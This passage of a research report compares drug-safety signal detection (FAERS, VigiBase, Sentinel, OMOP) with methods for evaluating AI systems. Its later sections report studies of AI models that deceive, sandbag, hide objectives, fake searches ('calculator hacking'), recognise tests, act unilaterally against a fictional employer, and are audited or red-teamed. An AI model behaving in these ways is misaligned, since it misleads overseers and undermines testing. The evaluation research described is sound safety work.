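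Voluntary reports are therefore best at catching rare, distinctive events that occur soon after exposure. The clotting syndrome met all three conditions. *Immunogenicity and clinical features relating to BNT162b2 messenger RNA COVID-19 vaccine* reports that symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination in the first 12 American patients. Narcolepsy was rare and distinctive but took longer to appear and diagnose. A heart attack in a 65-year-old who has taken a drug for three years meets none of the conditions.

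### Performance against known controls

Drug-safety researchers have measured their methods with known controls more often than people in most of the other fields have. Khouri and colleagues tested VigiBase on 165 real reactions and 234 pairs of drugs and events believed to be unrelated. All involved heart attacks, stomach bleeding, or liver or kidney injury. The results depended heavily on which reports they included:

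| Reports included | Real reactions missed | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All those naming the drug as a suspect | 59 of 165 | 17 of 234 |
| Only those from the drug's first five years on sale | 99 of 165 | 8 of 234 |
| Also those naming it as merely taken at the time | 40 of 165 | 88 of 234 |

In the first analysis, sensitivity was 64% and the false positive rate was 7%. If 20 of every 1,000 pairs that a regulator screened were real reactions, this method would flag about 13 of them along with 71 unrelated pairs. Sensitivity fell to 40% when the analysis used only the first five years of reports, the period when detection would help most. A Bayesian method gave almost the same results as the simpler one.

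Khouri and colleagues tried seven analyses. For almost 60% of the drug-reaction pairs, some analyses produced a signal and others did not, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could often choose an analysis that gave it. The team recommends publishing the analysis plan in advance and reporting several analyses. Real reactions tended to produce signals in more of the analyses, so agreement between them was informative.

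These tests may overstate how well the method works, since doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have already read about. Harpaz and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013 against 75 unrelated drug-reaction pairs. The FDA's score ranked a real reaction above an unrelated pair 70% of the time using only reports received by the end of 2007, and 77% of the time using reports up to the end of 2011. Some of the later reports may not have been independent warnings, because the FDA can begin investigating up to two years before it changes a label.

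### Missing reports, publicity and masking

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, or 85% for particular serious reactions, as summarised in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. If people under-reported every reaction to every drug equally, the ratios would stay about the same, but signals would take longer to appear. At 94%, it takes an average of 50 reactions to produce the three reports the usual threshold requires. The figure may have changed since that review, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) says that no current estimates exist for Germany.

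*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes how publicity from warnings about one drug can instead increase reports about it and similar drugs, as happened with other statins after cerivastatin was withdrawn. But it adds that recent studies have found publicity to matter less for signal detection than researchers once thought.

Reports about one drug can also mask a reaction to another. Suppose 4 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention an event, a share of 0.4%. The share for other drugs in the earlier example was 0.5%, so the ratio is only 0.8. But suppose one of those other drugs accounts for 5,000 of the 100,000 comparison reports, and for 400 of the 500 that mention the event. Removing its reports leaves 100 in 95,000, or about 0.1%. The ratio rises to 3.8, which is high enough for a signal.

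*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) found severe masking in American reports of bone death outside the jaw. The researchers checked 34 drugs they had no reason to connect with the condition. The median ratio should have been near 1 but was 0.16. More than half of the reported cases involved drugs that slow bone loss or HIV drugs that were the subject of lawsuits. Removing all reports about those drugs raised the median to 0.38, and also removing steroids raised it to 0.44. Masking this severe may be exceptional. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

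### How often signals lead to action

The FDA publishes lists of potential signals it finds in FAERS. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 of them from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 and acted on 322 of those (78%), changing the drug's label in 319 cases. Some decisions took years, and about 7% of signals at least three years old were still unresolved.

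FDA staff had already chosen these signals as worth listing, so the 78% does not measure how often a statistical flag is right. The European figures start from a much larger pool. Citeline, a trade publisher, reports that the EU assessed 26,000 potential signals in the six years from 2012, while the EMA's committee issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes.

Voluntary reports contribute to many of the most serious drug safety decisions. About two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, including withdrawals, relied on them, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. In a separate set of 228 FDA safety communications, the first signal came from FAERS, the FDA's adverse event reporting system, in 38% of cases and from randomised trials in 36%, according to *A stratification method based on clustering*.

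A label change does not prove that the drug caused the harm. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* found relevant published research on 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but the research supported the FDA's action for only 17 of them. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted before anyone had studied the question properly. This uncertainty also affects the test by Harpaz and colleagues, which counted label changes as real reactions. The FDA bases some label changes partly on voluntary reports, so the test may have partly measured how well the reports predict decisions that rely on them.

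## Searching healthcare databases for drug harms: FDA Sentinel and OMOP

Insurers and clinics record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Their databases can therefore reveal common harms that voluntary reports tend to miss, such as the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib (Vioxx).

More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib between its launch in May 1999 and its withdrawal in September 2004. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* describes the early warnings. A trial submitted to US regulators in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. At first, this seemed to mean that naproxen protected the heart. Regulators added a warning to rofecoxib's label in April 2002.

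The trial that led to rofecoxib's withdrawal found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues calculate in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) that the same rate among all users would mean about 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. The true number is probably lower, because many people took the drug only briefly and the risk in the trial appeared after 18 months.

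In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that would actively search for drug harms in the records of 100 million people, and the FDA built Sentinel.

### How Sentinel compares patients

The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes a network in which each insurer keeps its own records but converts them to a common format. The center sends every insurer the same program, and each insurer runs it and returns only summary results. By April 2024 the network covered 128.7 million currently enrolled people, along with many past members.

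These databases show who took a drug and who didn't, so analysts can calculate how often an illness occurs in each group, which they can't do with voluntary reports. But people who take a drug usually differ from those who don't, and analysts have two main ways to deal with this.

In a new-user cohort, analysts compare people starting a drug with similar people starting another treatment for the same condition. Suppose 10,000 people start each of two painkillers, and within a year 130 on the first and 100 on the second have heart attacks. Chance alone typically makes two such groups differ by about 15, so the difference of 30 deserves investigation. Analysts leave out long-standing users because anyone who had a heart attack soon after starting has probably stopped taking the drug or died. They also adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but insurers' records often omit other risks, such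 as smoking.

In a self-controlled design, each patient serves as their own comparison. Suppose 400 patients each took a drug for three months of the year in which they had a heart attack. If the drug had no effect, about 100 of the heart attacks would fall in those months. If 150 do, the rate on the drug is 1.8 times the rate off it. Fixed traits such as sex can't distort this comparison, but changes in health can. For example, a patient might take a painkiller for chest pain that was the first sign of the heart attack.

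Analysts who want an early warning must also check repeatedly as data arrive. If they test the accumulating data on a harmless drug ten times, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests keep the overall chance at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

### How soon databases could have flagged rofecoxib

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied a sequential test to old records from nine US health plans. The drugs studied included rofecoxib. The test detected four of five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began. The abstract doesn't specify which harm the test missed. Rofecoxib was withdrawn after 64 months on sale, so if monitoring had begun at launch, even a signal at 39 months would have come about two years before the withdrawal.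 The test raised no alarm for two drug-event pairs believed to be unrelated, but two clean results rule out only false positive rates above about 78%.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues looked at rofecoxib alone, using British general practitioners' records. They identified 3,218 users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure, and analysed them in two ways:

| Comparison | Increase in risk, all data | Data needed for a significant result |
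|---|---|---|
| Current users against past users | 18% | 3 years |
| Each patient's last three months against earlier periods | 83% | 2 years |

The second method was faster, but it may have exaggerated the risk. The comparison periods always came earlier, when rofecoxib was newer and fewer people were taking it, so patients would have been more likely to be taking it in their last three months even if it were harmless. The estimate was highest, at almost four times the normal risk, when the researchers used only the first two years of data. This bias could explain the high estimate, but so could the small number of cases. Running the same analysis on a harmless drug launched at about the same time would show how much of the increase was bias.

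*The Tell-Tale Heart* reports an even earlier sign. Heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. This evidence is weaker because the study compared total admissions with total prescriptions and did not check whether the admitted patients had taken the drug.

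A lack of data was only part of the reason for the delay. HealthDay reports that a later analysis combined the placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib. Data available by June 2001 showed a 35% increase in the risk of death or clot-related heart and circulation problems, which was barely statistically significant. A database signal might have prompted someone to combine the trials sooner, but people could also have explained it away, as they did the comparison with naproxen.

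### OMOP's test of the methods

Researchers use these methods on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they need to know how often the methods are right. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), which brought together the FDA, drug companies and academics, measured this by testing the methods on controls, which are cases where the answer is already known.

*Establishing Operating Characteristics of Active Surveillance Approaches* (Ryan, 2011) describes OMOP's first experiment. The team ran 13 methods on 10 databases, using 9 known harms and 44 drug-event pairs believed to be unrelated. Each method had adjustable settings, with 1,172 combinations in all.

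The team scored each method by how often it ranked a real harm above an unrelated pair, a measure called the AUC. The methods scored between 0.58 and 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. With thresholds set to detect half of the real harms, the methods flagged 16% to 30% of the unrelated pairs. With stricter thresholds that flagged only 10% of the unrelated pairs, they detected 9% to 33% of the real harms.

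The method with the highest AUC, a new-user design, detected 5 of the 9 harms at the usual threshold for statistical significance and flagged 8 of the 44 unrelated pairs. One harm it missed was bleeding caused by warfarin, which doctors prescribe to prevent clots. Because the test included only nine real harms, the method's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 85%. The results may also be too favourable, because the team reported each method at the settings that worked best on these same pairs.

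Checking several databases did not always expose a false alarm. *Highlights from the OMOP Annual Symposium* (Ryan, 2011) describes a supposed link between antibiotics and kidney failure that several methods found in several databases. Ryan suggests that doctors may have prescribed antibiotics for early symptoms of the kidney failure itself. If doctors everywhere do this, every database will contain the same error. Ryan also warns that estimates below a doubling of risk were more likely to be false. In the combined trials, rofecoxib's increase in risk was well below a doubling.

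OMOP then ran a larger experiment on four US insurance databases and one database of medical records. It used the 165 real harms and 234 unrelated pairs that Khouri and colleagues later used to test voluntary reports. *Replication of the OMOP experiment in Europe* (2013) repeated the test on six databases from Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands. In both the US and Europe, some analyses had an AUC above 0.8. Self-controlled designs did best in Europe.

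Khouri and colleagues found that voluntary reports had a sensitivity of 64% and a false positive rate of 7%, which implies an AUC of roughly 0.79. The databases' advantage is therefore less obvious than you might expect from their size. But the comparison may overstate how well voluntary reports perform, because the real harms were already known.

Results also depend on how programmers implement a method. *A Comparative Assessment of Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership and Mini-Sentinel Common Data* (2015) converted the records of 7.7 million members of the insurer Humana into the formats used by OMOP and by Sentinel's pilot, then tested for six known harms. A new-user method detected more of them in the pilot's format, mainly because the analytic choices in the two networks' programs differed. A self-controlled method gave similar results in both formats.

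### Calibrating with harmless drugs

Analysts can also use known controls to correct a new result. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues, who worked on OMOP, developed a method for this called empirical calibration. Analysts run the study's exact design on many drugs believed not to cause the illness. If the design were unbiased, the estimated risk ratios would scatter around 1. Analysts measure how far the estimates fall from 1, allowing for chance, and judge the new drug's estimate against that spread.

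Suppose a study estimates a new drug's risk ratio at 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 1.7. An ordinary test would put the probability of such a result from a harmless drug at less than one in a million. But if 15 of 50 harmless drugs also get estimates of 1.5 or more with the same design, the probability is about 30%. The ordinary test accounts only for random error, which is small in a large database, and ignores bias, which doesn't shrink as the database grows.

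Calibration depends on choosing good controls. Researchers usually count a drug as harmless for this purpose because nobody has found evidence that it causes the illness, but perhaps nobody has looked properly. If some of the "harmless" drugs do cause the illness, calibration will make real harms look ordinary. The controls must also be subject to the same biases as the new drug. Fifty skin creams would reveal little about the bias in a study of a heart drug, because doctors prescribe heart drugs to people who are already at risk of heart attacks. Calibration also can't recover a harm that the study design failed to detect.

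A known harm may be harder to detect than it was when the drug was new. Doctors who know that warfarin causes bleeding, for example, may avoid giving it to patients who bleed easily. OMOP's larger set also covers only four kinds of illness, all of which can appear suddenly, so results on it are weak evidence of how well the methods detect slow harms such as cancer. Ryan cautioned that the methods might be less accurate for a newly launched drug with few users than they were on all the available data.

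OMOP's successor, Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), still uses the common format and negative controls. Sentinel's analysts have used a known harm to check whether the pandemic distorted their data. They repeated an earlier study with records from 2020 to 2022 and found that changes in how people used healthcare had the greatest effect between March and July 2020. They now consider this when planning studies that include those months.

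### Suspected and unsuspected harms

Desai, Matheny and colleagues (2021), in *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*, distinguish between testing a suspected harm and searching for unsuspected ones. The same error rates have very different consequences for the two tasks. Suppose an analyst screens 10,000 drug-event pairs, of which 100 are real harms, using a method with 50% sensitivity and a 16% false positive rate, the best result at that sensitivity in OMOP's first experiment. Another analyst uses the same method on only 300 pairs that doctors or earlier trials had given some reason to suspect, of which 100 are real:

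| Pairs tested | Real harms detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, mostly unsuspected | 50 | 1,584 | 3% |
| 300, all suspected | 50 | 32 | 61% |

Even with a stricter threshold, most alarms in the wide search would be false. At a 10% false positive rate, the best method detected 33% of real harms, so the analyst would have 33 correct alarms and 990 false ones. The narrow search may also do worse than the table shows, because the bias that first made a pair look suspicious may also affect the database study. For example, if heart patients often take a drug, doctors may see many heart attacks among its users, and so will the analyst.

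### What the FDA has used Sentinel for

The FDA mainly uses Sentinel to investigate specific questions. The Sentinel Operations Center counts 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, some of which only developed new methods or measured how many people used a drug. Sentinel's data contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and informed five reviews of applications to sell drugs. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that no action was needed. Sentinel's own operators compiled these figures with the FDA, and the label changes and withdrawal might have happened without Sentinel.

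One label change began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking a beta-blocker, a heart drug that doctors also use to treat certain birthmarks. The FDA then used Sentinel to measure how often children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The agency combined the results with voluntary reports, published cases and poison-centre data, then added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers.

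Sentinel can also provide evidence against a suspected harm. A pregnancy registry suggested that the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil might cause heart defects in babies, but it included few women. Two Sentinel analyses found no association. This is only partly reassuring, because OMOP's early methods missed many known harms. A study designed around one drug and one illness may do better.

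By law, the FDA must check whether voluntary reports and Sentinel can answer a safety question before it requires a company to run its own study. By the end of 2024, it had judged Sentinel adequate for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs under this rule. In 2022–2024 alone, it judged Sentinel inadequate for 134 safety concerns, 125 of them identified before the drug's approval. Leaving out concerns about pregnancy, the main reasons were:

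| What was missing | Safety concerns affected |
|---|---|
| Structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Codes that could identify the condition adequately | 43 |
| A validated way of using codes to identify the condition | 25 |
| Information found only in doctors' notes or similar text | 25 |
| A long enough period of observation | 25 |
| A link to another data source, such as causes of death | 21 |
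| Records of non-prescription medicines | 9 |
| Enough patients | 3 |

(A concern can appear in more than one row.)

Having too few patients was a reason in only three cases. Adding another 100 million insurance records would solve few of these problems, because most came from what insurers record about each patient. Sentinel now also has medical records linked to insurance claims for more than 25 million people. These include test results and some doctors' notes, but using them alone means studying far fewer patients. Pregnancy is harder still to study, and the FDA has promised a standard process by September 2027 for deciding which studies to require.

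### TreeScan: searching without a suspect

Sentinel uses a program called TreeScan to look for harms nobody has suspected. TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree, with specific conditions grouped under broader categories, and checks both levels for an unusual number of cases after people start a drug. If five related stomach conditions each become slightly more common, none may stand out alone, but the group might. Because TreeScan makes thousands of comparisons, it requires stronger evidence for each one, which controls false alarms due to chance but not those due to bias.

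The FDA tried TreeScan on three drugs in 2022. For semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, TreeScan flagged nausea and constipation, which are known side effects, but also obesity and sleep apnoea, which patients probably had before they took the drug. For erenumab, which prevents migraines, the alerts included constipation and headache. TreeScan can therefore detect some real effects, but a reviewer must remove alerts caused by patients' existing illnesses.

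The FDA has since made these searches routine and applied them to at least five other widely used medicines. Two alerts led to formal reviews, but the FDA closed both reviews at the first stage because the alerts didn't warrant further evaluation. The assessment reports no case so far in which TreeScan discovered a previously unknown harm and the FDA confirmed it.

This record doesn't show that TreeScan would miss such a harm, because these drugs may have had none left to find. Sentinel's data go back to 2000, when rofecoxib was still on sale. The FDA could run TreeScan on the data from 2000 and 2001 for rofecoxib and a set of drugs that don't cause heart attacks, and see whether rofecoxib stands out.

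## What AI evaluation could borrow, and under what conditions

To justify using one of these practices on AI, we need evidence that it found hidden failures in its own field, that it did so because certain conditions held there, and that the same conditions hold for AI. A good record in another field is not evidence of the last point. Fuzzing finds thousands of bugs largely because crashes are easy to detect. Bad advice is harder to detect, so fuzzing's success is a poor guide to how well an automated search would find it.

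Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes a study that drew on experts in eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The experts agreed that every testing regime trades safety against aims such as efficiency and innovation, and that early design choices are hard to undo. Strict testing before release, as in aviation and nuclear power, gives strong assurance but costs a lot and adapts slowly. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing rely on more adaptive regimes, in which a test may serve mainly to reveal risks. (The American stress test fits this description poorly, since it sets capital requirements.)

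Microsoft cautions that no analogy fits AI perfectly, but it finds genome editing and nanoscience instructive because their risks, like those of AI, vary widely with the application. As an AI developer, Microsoft has an interest in flexible rules, but its caution is sound. We can check how well a practice fits by asking about triggers, the oracle, the response to testing and what the practice missed.

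### Where the triggers come from

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates much of the search for misbehaviour in AI models. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a scenario. In one, an AI system advising a wealth-management firm learns from a file that it will be told tomorrow to favour high-risk investments. An AI auditor then plays the user, invents the necessary files and tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. If the model refuses a request, the auditor can go back a few turns and try something else. Another AI system, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 traits, including deception.

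In a pilot with 111 seed instructions and 14 models, Petri elicited deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri still depends on human imagination, much as a HAZOP does. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones that people had written. The auditor can build on a promising conversation, as a fuzzer keeps a promising file, but it has no equivalent of code coverage to show how much behaviour remains untested. Anthropic added 70 scenarios in January 2026, including some about collusion between AI systems, but the total doesn't show how many important ones are missing.

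A bounty brings in more people's ideas. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent about 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its safeguards without finding a general way around them. It then opened a later version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through every level, one of them with a single general method. We may learn little from one group's clean result about what the next group will find, although the two versions differed, so the second result doesn't prove that the first search missed something. Anthropic could define success precisely, as getting answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions, but a company would find it harder to define success in a bounty for subtle flattery.

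Evaluators can instead take their triggers from real use, as drug regulators do, without waiting for the new model to harm anyone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does this. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations and compared the results.

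The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

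For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix. In a retrospective test, replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

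Replays need very large samples to find very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also lack requests that people will make only once a more capable model arrives. Outsiders seldom have access to recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own data.

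### Whether the judge recognises a failure

Some AI failures are as easy to check as a crash. A program can verify that an AI agent deleted the wrong file or sent a customer's address to a stranger. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends fixed rules for such objective criteria. The conditions that helped fuzzing therefore hold reasonably well for these failures.

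Testing for deception, flattery and bad advice requires a judge, either human or AI. The institute considers human assessment the most reliable but says it is hard to scale up. AI judges can read thousands of transcripts, but they can be inconsistent and may share the biases of the system being tested.

Anthropic found that when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. This measures consistency, not accuracy, since a judge that missed the same lie every time could still score consistently. It also found that GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did, while o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest score. Averaging several judges' scores reduces random disagreement but doesn't remove any bias the judges share. Anthropic advises researchers to calibrate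 the judge against human-reviewed transcripts, which amounts to using known controls.

False alarms are a problem here too, because many of the failures are rare. Calculator hacking, for example, occurs in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. If a grader caught every case but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless conversations, roughly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

The OpenAI forecasts could look accurate even if the graders missed most cases, because the researchers used the same graders before and after release and the graders could have missed them both times. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated, but they acknowledge that detecting strategic deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. Future models may omit or disguise the relevant steps.

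A judge can also record an action correctly while people misread its significance. In some Petri scenarios, models working inside a fictional company sent evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as harmless. Anthropic suggests the models were partly responding to how the story was told. The rate of such reports in a dramatic scenario may therefore poorly predict behaviour in an ordinary office.

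### Telling a test from real use

Many AI models, like banks but unlike valves, can distinguish a test from real use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model mentioned being in a test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

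More recent studies have asked models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

These figures depend on the choice of material. The model that wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and questions chosen to suit one model worked less well on others. Williams and colleagues found a much sharper distinction when they compared OpenAI's tests with real ChatGPT use:

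| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when researchers asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about how people oversee or score the model | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |

(The last figure covers only alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating.)

Models' written reasoning reveals only part of their ability to recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found a pattern in each model's internal activity that partly distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal pattern barely predicted which responses did contain one. A low rate of explicit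 mentions is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't recognize tests.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because its actions appear to have no real consequences. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

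*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reports that Knecht and colleagues added and removed explicit mentions of being tested in the reasoning of open models, and found that this had at most a small effect on the answers. But if these statements are a poor guide to what a model has detected, the model may still recognise the test after they are removed. The same paper cites evidence that knowledge about tests, acquired in training, may make models behave more safely without any explicit mention. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

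Given the 99% recognition rate, evaluators can't simply apply the rule of three to a series of tests with no failures and treat the result as an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. The recognition rate does not mean that 99% of test results are wrong.

### Secret and varied tests

Bank supervisors can keep their loss model secret so that banks don't know which loans it underestimates. AI evaluators can keep questions private so that a model can't learn the answers in training. But keeping questions private doesn't hide that the model is being tested. In the OpenAI study, the private tests were as easy to recognise as the public ones. Most of the clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution".

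Varying the tests has the same limitation if every version looks like a test. A CISA red team can surprise defenders because its attack arrives through the same channels as a real one. The closest AI counterpart is replaying real conversations. When Williams and colleagues applied the three measures in the table to replays, the results were all within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make invented scenarios more realistic. Researchers rewrote the seed instructions and added a program that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be redone. Together, the changes reduced explicit evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

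To make the tests more realistic, the researchers had placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among mundane details, but some models appeared to miss them. A model that misses an opportunity to cheat gets the same good score as one that notices it and declines. To tell them apart, evaluators could check whether the model had read the relevant file, or ask it about the contents after the test.

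Some clues that a model is being tested cannot be removed without abandoning the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI. A model may reasonably treat such a task as a test, however realistic the details are. These tasks are also the least likely to appear in replays of past conversations.

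Developers can at least report how recognisable their tests are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model voices awareness of being evaluated in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of whether users could talk the model out of its safety rules, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was trying to do so. This comparison takes little effort and would expose a badly unrealistic test, though it can't detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

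### Planted faults and blind audits

AI researchers can test auditors by training a model to have a hidden fault and checking whether the auditors find it without being told what it is. This gives AI researchers an advantage over nuclear engineers, who can't build a faulty reactor to test inspectors.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems used to rate it, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the aim. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. One fault and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the exercise showed that such an audit can succeed.

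In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, using an AI investigator instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which is a latent failure with a specific trigger. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

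| Investigator's tools | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Ordinary conversation and varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Petri helped with some behaviours but distracted the investigator from others. Its standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, which most of these models had not learned to do. Sheshadri and colleagues used an early version of Petri with a fairly small investigator model, so a newer combination might do better.

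Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. The easiest group had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. No extra tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that acquires a fault by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones because the extra training changes only a small part of the model.

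At these rates, a clean audit is only modest reassurance. If a model has a 50% chance of a hidden fault and the audit gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 30% if the audit catches 58% of faults, and to about 44% if it catches 22%.

Real audits give false alarms, and AuditBench can't measure them well because every model has a planted fault and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team trained two models to sandbag, which means performing worse on a test than they could, and trained three harmless models to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

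The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Training revealed the full ability of both sandbagging models, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Training may therefore be better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

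The first team had designed the models to fool the auditors, so accidental faults might be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't establish error rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round. OMOP's larger experiment on drug harms used about 400 known controls. AI evaluators could fairly cheaply build sets of that size, include many harmless models, and publish an audit method's error rates beside its findings.

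### Hazard analysis, risk estimates and incident reports

STPA avoids the problem of evaluation awareness because no model runs during the analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Simon Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published argument for how a developer could safely use an untrusted AI agent. Mylius listed commands that could be unsafe in that arrangement and worked out how some of them might come about. He concluded that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

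STPA suits AI because its diagram can include the people and software around a model, such as the staff who review alerts and whoever can shut the model down. Analysts can ask what happens if an alert arrives too late without understanding how the model works internally. However, the study doesn't show that STPA finds more problems than another method would if equally skilled analysts used it. Showing this would take several independent teams, as with the car and hospital studies.

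Probabilistic risk assessment is harder to transfer. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a procedure in which assessors examine a model's capabilities and other features, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and rate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. They must also record their evidence and assumptions. Nuclear analysts could draw on equipment failure records and physical models, but AI assessors have little comparable data on rare disasters. A new model may also make old failure rates obsolete within months.

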